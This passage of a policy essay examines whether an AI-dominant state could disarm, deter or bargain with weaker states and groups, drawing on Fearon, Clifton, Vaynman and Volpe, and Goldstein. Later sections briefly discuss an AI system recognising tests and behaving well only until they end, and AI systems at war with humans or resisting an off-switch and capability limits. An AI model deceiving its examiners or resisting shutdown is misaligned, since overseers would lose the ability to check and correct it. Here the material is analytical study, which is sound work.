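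Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are more cautious than Aschenbrenner. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which AI gives a state sweeping advantages but its rivals keep their nuclear deterrents, from a "strategic monopoly", in which those deterrents no longer work. A cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure could give a state subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly might come from sensors that made the oceans "transparent", AI that found every mobile launcher, or a missile shield. They say the only country with superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Fearon could accept that subnuclear dominance is possible but still deny that a strategic monopoly is.

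### What divides the two sides

Much of the disagreement is about time. Fearon expects opponents to notice a growing threat to their arsenals and respond. He also thinks turning brilliant designs into working weapons takes a while, because people have to build factories, train troops and make thousands of small decisions. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, with robots doing the building.

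*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), uses a hypothetical example to illustrate what such a speed-up could mean for submarines. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would advance by a century by 2040. The last of the twelve submarines that the United States is now building to carry its nuclear missiles would then be out of date before its first deployment. The paper notes that experts disagree widely about how much AI will speed up science.

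The two sides also differ on how sure an attacker has to be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the AGI race, includes a formula for an ordinary nuclear stand-off. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage if it fails, and *I* is the cost of trying. The table uses invented numbers, with *I* set at 10.

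| Chance of disarming the enemy | Prize needed if failure costs 1,000 | Prize needed if failure costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,020 | 10,020 |
| 90% | 122 | 1,122 |
| 99% | 20 | 111 |

An AI lead can therefore remove much of a weak state's protection without making the strike perfect. Raising the chance of success from 90 to 99 percent cuts the prize needed to justify an attack from 122 to 20. Fearon mostly argues that an attacker could not be highly confident of success, which is a problem because a reckless leader might attack without high confidence. But if the weak state's weapons also become ten times as destructive, the necessary prize rises back to 111. AI might improve both the strike and the weapons, and nobody knows which would improve faster.

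For the AGI race itself, the same paper assumes that the winner dominates its rivals so completely that they cannot retaliate. Fearon disputes this assumption, so the model cannot settle the argument.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney distinguishes a "decisive" advantage, with which a country would almost certainly get its way against any rival, from an "overwhelming" one, with which it would also suffer almost no losses. Delaney thinks that an attack with tiny drones could leave dozens of enemy warheads in working order, so a country with a decisive advantage might still put its own cities at risk. The United States would very probably win a war with North Korea, but the prospect of serious losses has protected the Kim family. A dominant AI power would need an overwhelming advantage to avoid being deterred in the same way.

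Fearon seems more persuasive about Russia and China than about North Korea, because he limits his claim to arsenals that are well hidden and well dispersed. Russia and China have more warheads, vast territory and submarines at sea, while North Korea is small and has little ability to hide launchers underwater. It may be the first nuclear state that a leading AI power could disarm, although it would still have its artillery near Seoul. Over a longer period, Fearon's argument depends on nobody inventing something that defenders cannot counter, which is hard to be sure of.

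His argument also assumes that the dominant power has cities it does not want to lose. An AI system acting on its own might not care about cities, but it would still need chips and electricity. Delaney notes that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could badly damage both over a wide area. Weaker actors could threaten such an AI only while it depended on equipment they could reach.

### How weak states might react to a growing lead

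A weak state that fears losing its deterrent may act dangerously before the other side can disarm it. Karl Mueller, in the same RAND collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, right or wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025) warns that the mere impression that a rival can find a state's warheads and submarines could undermine deterrence.

A weaker state might react by making retaliation automatic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that letting machines decide on a nuclear launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. North Korea moved some way in this direction in 2022, when it adopted a law ordering an immediate and automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system. Such a policy discourages attacks on the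 leadership, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

Rivals could also attack the AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues expect major powers to threaten to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominance, by cyberattack or by bombing its data centres. Their leverage would be greatest before the leader had its decisive weapons, when the leader would also have most reason to hurry. Iraq and North Korea faced a similar problem, though as the weaker side, because each was most exposed to attack while its bomb was unfinished.

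### Small states with new weapons

Aschenbrenner worries that even a weak state such as North Korea could steal a superintelligent AI, use it to speed up its biological weapons programme and hold other countries hostage. He proposes that the United States and its allies keep their lead and use it to stop such weapons from spreading.

In a scenario one AI-safety writer described in 2026, the leading countries gain a near-monopoly on military power through a treaty or a war. Their dominance is much firmer than the American lead of 2000. But science and industry also advance elsewhere, and small states eventually learn to build terrible weapons, which they might use to protect their sovereignty or extract concessions.

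The leading countries' AI might design excellent missile interceptors, but protection against engineered diseases could require living in bunkers for a while or injecting everyone with microscopic machines. The writer thinks voters would reject this. If officials said everyone needed the injections because Eritrea (his hypothetical example) might have a biological weapon, people would ask why nobody was stopping Eritrea from making one.

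He therefore thinks the leading countries would more likely intervene to prevent the weapons. They would offer to guarantee each government's sovereignty if it accepted AI surveillance and gave up its most dangerous weapons, and they would offer nuclear states extra compensation. If a nuclear state refused, bee-sized drones might cut the wires in its missiles.

This plan has the same parts as American policy after 1991. The voluntary bargain resembles the one Libya accepted, and the invasion of Iraq was meant to achieve forcible disarmament. The plan assumes that the leading countries would know who was building weapons, but Washington got this wrong in 2003.

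### Would better surveillance have prevented the Iraq war?

Continuous surveillance would have recorded Iraq's secret destruction of its weapons in 1991 and supplied the proof that Iraqi officials later lacked. It would also have made it harder for anyone in Washington to claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

But the surveillance would have to be extremely accurate, because innocent laboratories far outnumber guilty ones. Suppose that the leading countries watch 10,000 biology laboratories and that ten of them secretly make weapons. If the system catches 99 percent of the guilty laboratories and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones, it will produce about 110 alarms, 100 of them false. If it wrongly flags only one innocent laboratory in 10,000, it will produce about 11 alarms, one of them false. The second system would be accurate enough to justify sending inspectors,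 but if the leading countries automatically attacked after every alarm, about one attack in eleven would still hit an innocent laboratory.

Pruet and colleagues warn that advances made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible to see from outside. They leave open whether AI will make important discoveries there. If it does, a government could design a weapon without building anything as conspicuous as a reactor, although someone would still have to build the weapon.

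Perfect surveillance of laboratories would not show what a government intends to do later. An American official who knew in 2003 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction could still have argued that Saddam Hussein hoped to rearm and should be removed. Surveillance would do even less to restrain leaders who had other reasons for war.

The governments that refuse surveillance are the ones the leading countries would most want to watch. They would have good reason to refuse, because a complete record of where their weapons and leaders are would help an attacker. Until someone forced surveillance on them or spied on them successfully, deciding whether to attack them would involve the same guesswork as the 2003 decision to invade Iraq.

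A dominant AI power might also attack on weaker evidence than Bush had, because it would expect to lose less by attacking. In the earlier preventive-war example, war looked worthwhile once the chance of a weapons programme passed 25 percent. If AI cut the attacker's expected losses from intervening to a tenth, the threshold would fall to 2.5 percent. At that threshold, the attacker would find no programme 39 times out of 40, and it might still consider the policy a success, because the calculation leaves out the harm to the country it attacked. Better surveillance would reduce the number of mistakes, but lower losses for the attacker could increase it again.

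### Threats from groups without territory

The United States faced four hostile governments, but if AI makes weapons of mass destruction cheap, a dominant power may have to worry about thousands of small groups and individuals. Fearon, who strongly doubts that AI will end nuclear deterrence, considers this the more serious danger. If people everywhere could design and release a deadly, highly infectious disease, he writes, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

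The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much a lack of expertise has mattered. It had plenty of money and wanted to kill many people. It tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax, but both efforts failed, and its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. In 1995 it released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Many more would have died if the sarin had been pure. A capable AI could have helped the cult correct these mistakes.

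Fearon notes that even a group that knows how to make a chemical or biological agent must still produce it in quantity and deliver it, which is difficult and gives investigators more chances to notice. A contagious disease would remove much of that difficulty because it spreads by itself, but experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective one.

If individuals can start a pandemic, even very rare malice would be a problem. Suppose one person in 100 million has the desire and the means to do so. That is 80 people worldwide. If each has a 1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year, there is a 55 percent chance that at least one succeeds that year.

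The American record offers little guidance on how to deal with these 80 people. Washington could threaten Gaddafi because he had a country to lose, and bargain with him because he wanted trade and recognition. A group whose members are scattered or unknown has no capital to bomb and no oil exports to block. Some groups would want money or political concessions, but a cult that hopes to end the world may want nothing anyone could offer. Even a group willing to bargain might split, with one faction taking the payment and another keeping the weapon.

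Paying would also be riskier than it was with North Korea, whose threat few governments could copy. If a threat required only a stolen AI model and a small laboratory, far more actors could imitate it, and the lack of imitators after 1994 would be very weak evidence about what to expect. The argument for refusing every demand is stronger when there are many challengers, as the chain-store game suggests, but only if they can be deterred.

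Governments would still matter because most groups live in some government's territory. After September 2001 the United States held the Taliban responsible for sheltering al-Qaeda and overthrew them. A dominant AI power could similarly demand that other governments police their laboratories and computers, and their fear of punishment would then work roughly as it did in the four cases. This would not help against an attacker living in the dominant power's own cities.

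Fearon hopes that the United States and China will cooperate to keep such weapons from spreading, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. He expects it to be harder this time, because the biological research involved also has enormous benefits and is difficult to monitor.

### Leverage as a protection

The discussion so far has treated weaker actors' ability to do terrible harm as a danger. A 2025 LessWrong post, *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant*, considers whether it might also protect people. "Offense-dominant" weapons are much cheaper to use than to defend against. The post, written in two hours to test some ideas, presents its title as an open question.

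In the post's scenario, a few politicians and company executives control superintelligent AI, and almost nobody else has any economic or military power. Some of these people might want to stop supporting everyone else and use the resources for their own projects, while others would be at least slightly altruistic. An altruist with a sufficiently destructive weapon could threaten to use it if the others moved against the population. The post compares this to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons stop the far stronger United States from imposing its wishes.

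Powell's measure of resolve suggests that the altruist's threat could work. Suppose the selfish faction would lose only 1 by supporting the population, because AI has made everything so cheap, and either side would lose 100 in a disaster. The selfish faction should then run at most a 1 percent risk of disaster to avoid providing that support. If the altruist would count the loss of the population as 20, he should run a risk of up to 20 percent to prevent it. Small demands are the easiest to extort, and a decent life for everyone would be a small demand in a rich enough world.

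But carrying out the threat might kill the people it was meant to protect, which gives the other side a reason to doubt it. Someone decent also has to hold the weapon. North Korea is an awkward comparison because its bombs protect a government that treats its own people terribly, and those people have no similar leverage over their rulers. When a reader raised this objection, the author accepted it and said that North Korea would have been better off if it had never obtained the bomb. Some of the few people in control of AI might want to oppress or harm others, and weapons like these would protect them too.

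The author does not want ordinary people to protect themselves in this way. He expects defence to fail if there are too many threats, since launching two pandemics at once takes far fewer resources than preparing for several. He thinks giving everyone unrestricted access to superintelligence would be close to giving each North Korean a nuclear bomb. This protection therefore requires the number of weapon holders to be small, and everyone else would have to hope that at least one of those holders cared about them.

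## Could a dominant AI power make and verify better bargains?

If a dominant AI power still had something to fear from weaker actors, it would have to bargain with some of them. The American bargains failed for a few recurring reasons: new presidents abandoned their predecessors' promises, inspectors could not see everything, and the benefits offered in return came late or were not what the other government most wanted. AI might ease some of these problems and make others worse.

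### Promises written in code

Iran could not know in 2015 what the next American president would do. An AI system might be easier to predict. If it made decisions by a procedure that others could read, a weaker government could check whether the system would attack a state that had disarmed.

Clifton describes an idealised version of this, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Clifton's figures, each loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and lose 2.

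Tennenholtz has each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. Suppose one player submits a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. If the other player submits the same program, both cooperate and lose only 1; otherwise the first program defects and the other player loses at least 2. When both submit this program, neither can gain by switching, so Tennenholtz calls the result a *program equilibrium*. The players can trust each other even if they meet only once and no court enforces the deal.

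Real governments would need something more flexible, since this program would defect against one that differed by a comma. Clifton treats how to design such programs for more general situations as an open problem. A more basic limit is that the prisoner's dilemma assumes both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, while a dominant power that could win a war with few losses might prefer the war. Its code would then accurately show that the system was going to attack, which would not reassure the other side.

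Two governments could also delegate enforcement to a system that both trusted. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran had no good remedy if the United States broke its word. A jointly built system could have held a large American deposit and paid it to Iran when Washington reimposed sanctions. But a deposit will not stop a government that expects to gain more than that amount by breaking the deal. A dominant power might also seize the computers that run the system.

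### Could the weaker side trust what it read?

Engineers train today's most capable AI systems rather than writing readable rules for them, and the result is a vast set of numbers that even the engineers understand poorly. The philosopher Simon Goldstein adds in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that these systems often behave unpredictably in situations that differ from their tests.

Testing would therefore give a weaker government limited assurance. Suppose a system keeps its promise in all but one in a million situations. If the government tests 10,000 situations at random, it has a 99 percent chance of finding no violation. A system much more capable than its examiners might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. The examiners could use their own AI, but a weak state might have to get it from the dominant power. Clifton leaves open how parties with very unequal abilities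 should inspect each other.

Even a government that understood the code would still need to know that the code controlled the weapons. Clifton describes two robots that play the prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but neither can be sure that the program's output decides which button the other robot presses. A dominant power could similarly show other governments one system and run a different one.

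The dominant power could also retrain the system after signing the agreement, or new people could take control and replace it. A similar problem ended the agreement with Iran. An AI system could outlast several presidents, but its promises would last only as long as its controllers were willing to leave it alone. They could make changes slower and more visible, for instance by requiring several governments to approve each update, but the dominant power would have to want such a restriction and continue to want it.

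A growing lead would make a dominant power less likely to keep its bargains. Suppose it would gain 30 by breaking a bargain but suffer 50 in damage from the weaker side's retaliation. It then has good reason to keep its word. If technical progress halves that damage every year, the damage falls to 25 after one year, and the power would gain by breaking the bargain. American superiority changed fairly slowly after 1991, but an AI lead might grow a great deal during a single agreement.

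A reputation for restraint, the remedy that Cebul and colleagues propose, may not solve this either. It works partly because a power that cheats loses that reputation, but a power that expected soon to need nobody's cooperation would have little reason to protect it.

Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, discusses a more drastic way to reassure rivals. The United States could deliberately leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable to attack, so that rivals could punish it for misbehaving. Mueller notes that this would be hard to arrange, because private companies own most of the infrastructure and much of it is redundant. It would also expose the country to attackers who had no interest in the bargain. Still, the idea addresses the right problem, because the weaker side needs some way to punish betrayal.

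AI could help promises outlast the leader who made them, if that leader's successors can't easily change the system. But it would probably make the assurance dilemma worse, because the stronger side would have even less to fear from breaking its word.

### Why AI is harder to inspect than a reactor

Limits on military AI are hard to check because civilian and military AI often look the same. But governments accepted nuclear inspections even though the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the difference with what they call integration, which is how widely a country uses a technology across its armed forces and economy. They classified 24 weapons technologies by integration and by how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones.

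| | Narrow use | Use almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to an agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements possible with limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and space technology: almost no agreements |

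Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone", where inspectors would need to see a great deal to catch cheating and would learn too many other secrets in the process. An IAEA inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector checking an advanced AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and details of how the armed forces use it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI" in their chapter of the RAND collection.

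Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members would put digital watermarks in military systems, or run them on special chips and isolated networks. They would sell advanced military AI only to buyers who did the same. Vaynman and Volpe point out that policy has separated military from civilian technology before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in remote underground silos and the space rockets stood above ground, which made them easy to tell apart.

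A cheater would leave out the watermark, and Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel could work only if cheating brought a small and short-lived advantage. They also assume that the United States and China stay roughly equal. The proposal is therefore designed for a world without a dominant AI power, and its conditions would probably not hold if there were one.

Narrower agreements may be more practical. *AI and Arms Control* concludes that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, but that governments might restrict particular uses, as they did when they banned permanently blinding lasers. However, politics can stop inspections even when they are easy to carry out. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, notes that New START expired in February 2026. It was the last binding transparency arrangement for American and Russian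 strategic nuclear forces. Long-range missiles are in the easiest category in the table, so the difficulty of inspecting them is unlikely to be the main reason the treaty lapsed.

### AI as the inspector

AI could also help inspectors look for other weapons. It could search satellite photographs and shipping records for signs of a hidden centrifuge hall far faster than human analysts could. Vaynman (2021) warns in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that better monitoring does not always make arms control easier, because the information that shows a country is complying can also help an enemy attack it.

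According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, the effect of a new technology depends on three things: how much a state can learn without the other side's cooperation, whether states can demonstrate control over the information, and whether the technology makes hiding easier. A dominant AI power could probably learn a great deal without the other side's cooperation. That would reduce its need for inspectors, but a weak state that relied on hidden missile launchers would have more reason to keep inspectors out. In the 1990s, Iraq already suspected that UN inspections were a cover for overthrowing Saddam Hussein.

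One remedy would be a machine that checked a single fact, such as whether a warhead was genuine, and revealed nothing else. Clifton mentions *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let one party prove a statement without disclosing the information behind it, and researchers have proposed a physical version for warheads. The weaker side would still have to trust the machine, so a simple device that both sides could build and take apart would probably suit the weaker side better than an advanced AI that only the stronger side understood.

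Counting the weapons also wouldn't show who would win a war. Clifton cites a model by the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, in which each side keeps its true strength secret. A peaceful settlement is possible only if it gives each side at least what the strongest version of that side would expect from fighting. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and the strongest versions of the two sides would expect to win 70 percent and 60 percent of the time. Before subtracting the harm from war, they would want 130 between them. With only 100 to share, they can settle only if war would do them at least 30 worth of harm in total.

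So if AI greatly reduced the losses from war, some disputes that are not now worth fighting over would lose their peaceful solution. Better information could offset this. Clifton imagines a war simulator that both sides trust, so that they could divide the prize according to its result instead of fighting. But each side would have to report its own strength, and might prefer to lie.

### Would abundance make payment easy?

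If AI made the American economy a hundred times larger, the United States could afford the $400 million it spent on the North Korean deal as easily as it can afford $4 million now. Fuel, food and power stations would be trivial concessions, and the dominant power would have no excuse for delivering them late.

But a weak side with a strong bargaining position can demand almost as much as the other side would lose by refusing, regardless of what the fuel costs to provide. A richer country has more to lose. If its economy grew a hundredfold and a weapon could still destroy the same fraction of it, the largest demand the weapon could support would also grow a hundredfold. The number of claimants might rise too. If each payment became a hundred times easier to afford but a thousand groups could demand one, the total burden would be ten times that of a single payment today.

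Much also depends on what the weaker side wants. A government that needs oil may be satisfied once it has enough. But Gaddafi and Iran mainly wanted promises they could rely on, and Kim Jong Un wants recognition. Greater wealth doesn't make promises more believable or increase the supply of status or territory. Abundance would probably have helped sustain the North Korean freeze, but it is hard to see how it would have saved the agreement with Iran.

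Goldstein suggests trade as a way to make peace more valuable, since many scholars think that trading partners fight less. Mueller thinks that rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well. But if a dominant AI power could make almost everything for itself, it would lose little by stopping trade, while the weaker country might depend on that trade completely. The weaker country would then have a strong reason to keep the bargain, and the dominant power would have hardly any.

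### Refusing extortion

A dominant AI power could instead adopt a policy of never giving in to extortion. The table uses Clifton's figures for a simple threat. The last row applies to surrogate goals, a proposal that works differently.

| What happens | Threatener's result | Target's result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes a threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target gives in | 5 | −5 |
| The target refuses and suffers the harm | −2 | −10 |
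| The target refuses and loses only a surrogate goal | −1.9 | 0 |

The threatener gains 5 if the target gives in and loses 2 if it refuses, so a threat is worth making only if the chance that the target gives in is above about 29 percent. A rational opponent would therefore not threaten a target that everyone knew would always refuse. An AI system could perhaps prove that it would refuse by showing its code, which a president cannot do.

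The main objection is that some threateners will not believe the policy, or will carry out the threat regardless. The target then loses 10 instead of 5, so refusing is better than giving in only if it prevents more than half of the threats. If the harm is 1,000, as it might be with a nuclear weapon or a pandemic, refusing has to prevent more than 99.5 percent of them. Some threateners would certainly act against their own interests. In experiments where one person proposes how to split some money and another can accept or cancel the deal, people often cancel unfair splits and leave with nothing.

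A policy of refusal may also start a race, in which an AI power hurries to commit itself to refusing a threat while its opponent hurries to commit itself to carrying it out. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because the other must then swerve or crash. If both do this at once, they crash. Transparency could expose a dangerous commitment early, but it also makes commitments more tempting, because a commitment is useless if the other side can't see it. Clifton suggests that each side could commit to carrying out its threat only if the other rejects a particular compromise. This works if they have similar ideas of a reasonable compromise.

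The power would also have to recognise extortion. Under a strict rule against paying extortion, the United States might have rejected the 1994 deal with North Korea, which was at most partly extortion and probably worth the money.

### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann, a researcher on conflict involving AI, proposed surrogate goals in 2017. An AI system with a surrogate goal would act as if it cared about something harmless as much as its real goals. For instance, it might treat the deletion of a meaningless file as just as bad as the loss of a city. If threatening the file were slightly easier than threatening the city, a rational threatener would choose the file. If negotiations then failed, the threatener would delete the file and nobody would die.

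The proposal doesn't stop the extortion. In the table, the target still loses 5 whenever it gives in, so the surrogate goal helps only when it refuses. If it gives in 80 percent of the time, its average loss is 6 under an ordinary threat (80 percent of 5 plus 20 percent of 10) and 4 with the surrogate goal.

The main objection is that the threatener must believe the AI will make real sacrifices to protect something worthless. It has good reason to doubt this, because the AI adopted the goal to deflect threats. The AI's controllers would also be tempted to overrule it. Voters who might accept sending oil to North Korea to protect Seoul would surely object to sending it to protect a file. Kim would be unwise to trade his artillery for a threat against a file when his survival depended on the United States taking that threat seriously.

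Clifton also warns that the reasoning that led the AI to adopt a surrogate goal might lead it to adopt another to protect the first, and so on. Because each new goal has to be a more attractive target than the last, the AI could end up giving away much more than it would have with only one.

### When AI is the other side

Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to a possible war between humans and AI systems that have roughly human-level power and conflicting goals. He thinks war is a serious risk for three reasons, even though a deal would be better for both sides.

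Humans and AI systems may disagree about who would win a war between them. AI capabilities are hard to measure, there has never been such a war, and people may underestimate systems they are used to treating as tools. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war would destroy a fifth of it. If the AI systems give themselves an 80 percent chance of winning, they expect 64 from war. If humans give themselves a 60 percent chance, they expect 48. Together the two sides would accept no less than 112, so no division of the 100 will satisfy both.

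AI systems may also be gaining power quickly, and humans might attack early, as the United States attacked Iraq, because they expect a worse bargain later. Fearon has argued that rational opponents can often adjust their bargains to gradual changes in power, so Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps. Some compromises would themselves shift power. If AI systems accept an off-switch, for example, they become weaker and less able to enforce whatever humans promised in return. Libya was in a similar position after it shipped out its centrifuges.

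Third, a war might be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes stop at borders or spare each other's civilians, partly because each side has borders and civilians of its own. AI systems may have neither, and their data centres may be in human cities.

Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast those capabilities grow, giving AI systems property rights so that they can trade, and even giving them their own territory. Better measurement seems the easiest to defend, since it would be useful whether or not AI systems ever bargained as a group. Limits on capability growth would prevent sudden shifts in power, but AI systems might resist them for the same reasons Iran resisted limits on centrifuges.

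His argument excludes AI systems that are dramatically stronger than humans, because the stronger side's losses from conflict shrink towards nothing as the gap grows, leaving it little reason to negotiate. The American record does not cover that case either, since all four states could do at least some harm to American troops or allies.

### Which lessons carry over?

The last column shows how confident one can be that each lesson would hold for a dominant AI power. These ratings are judgements based mainly on four countries.

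| Lesson from the American record | What caused it | Is the cause present with AI? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak state can deter a much stronger one | War would cost the stronger side too much | Yes, unless the AI power can disarm opponents almost perfectly | Medium |
| Weak states resist if they expect punishment even after complying | The stronger side can attack just as easily afterwards | Yes, and more so if its lead keeps growing | High |
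| Promises may not outlast the leaders who made them | Successors could drop them at little cost | Partly; an AI system could last longer, but its controllers could change it | Medium |
| Payment in stages holds up better than one large payment | Each side keeps something it can withhold | Yes, while the weaker side keeps some leverage | Medium |
| Hidden weapons, or the fear of them, can lead to war | Inspectors could not see everything | Yes for copied models and viruses, less so for large data centres | Medium to high |
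| Aid alone does not buy disarmament | Rulers cared most about their own survival | Yes for governments; unknown for AI systems | High for governments, low for AI systems |
| Paying one challenger attracted few clear imitators | Few governments could make a similar threat | No, if AI makes terrible weapons cheap | Low |
| Leaders underestimate what follows a quick victory | They planned for the invasion and neglected the occupation | Probably, if people make the decision; AI might forecast better | Medium |
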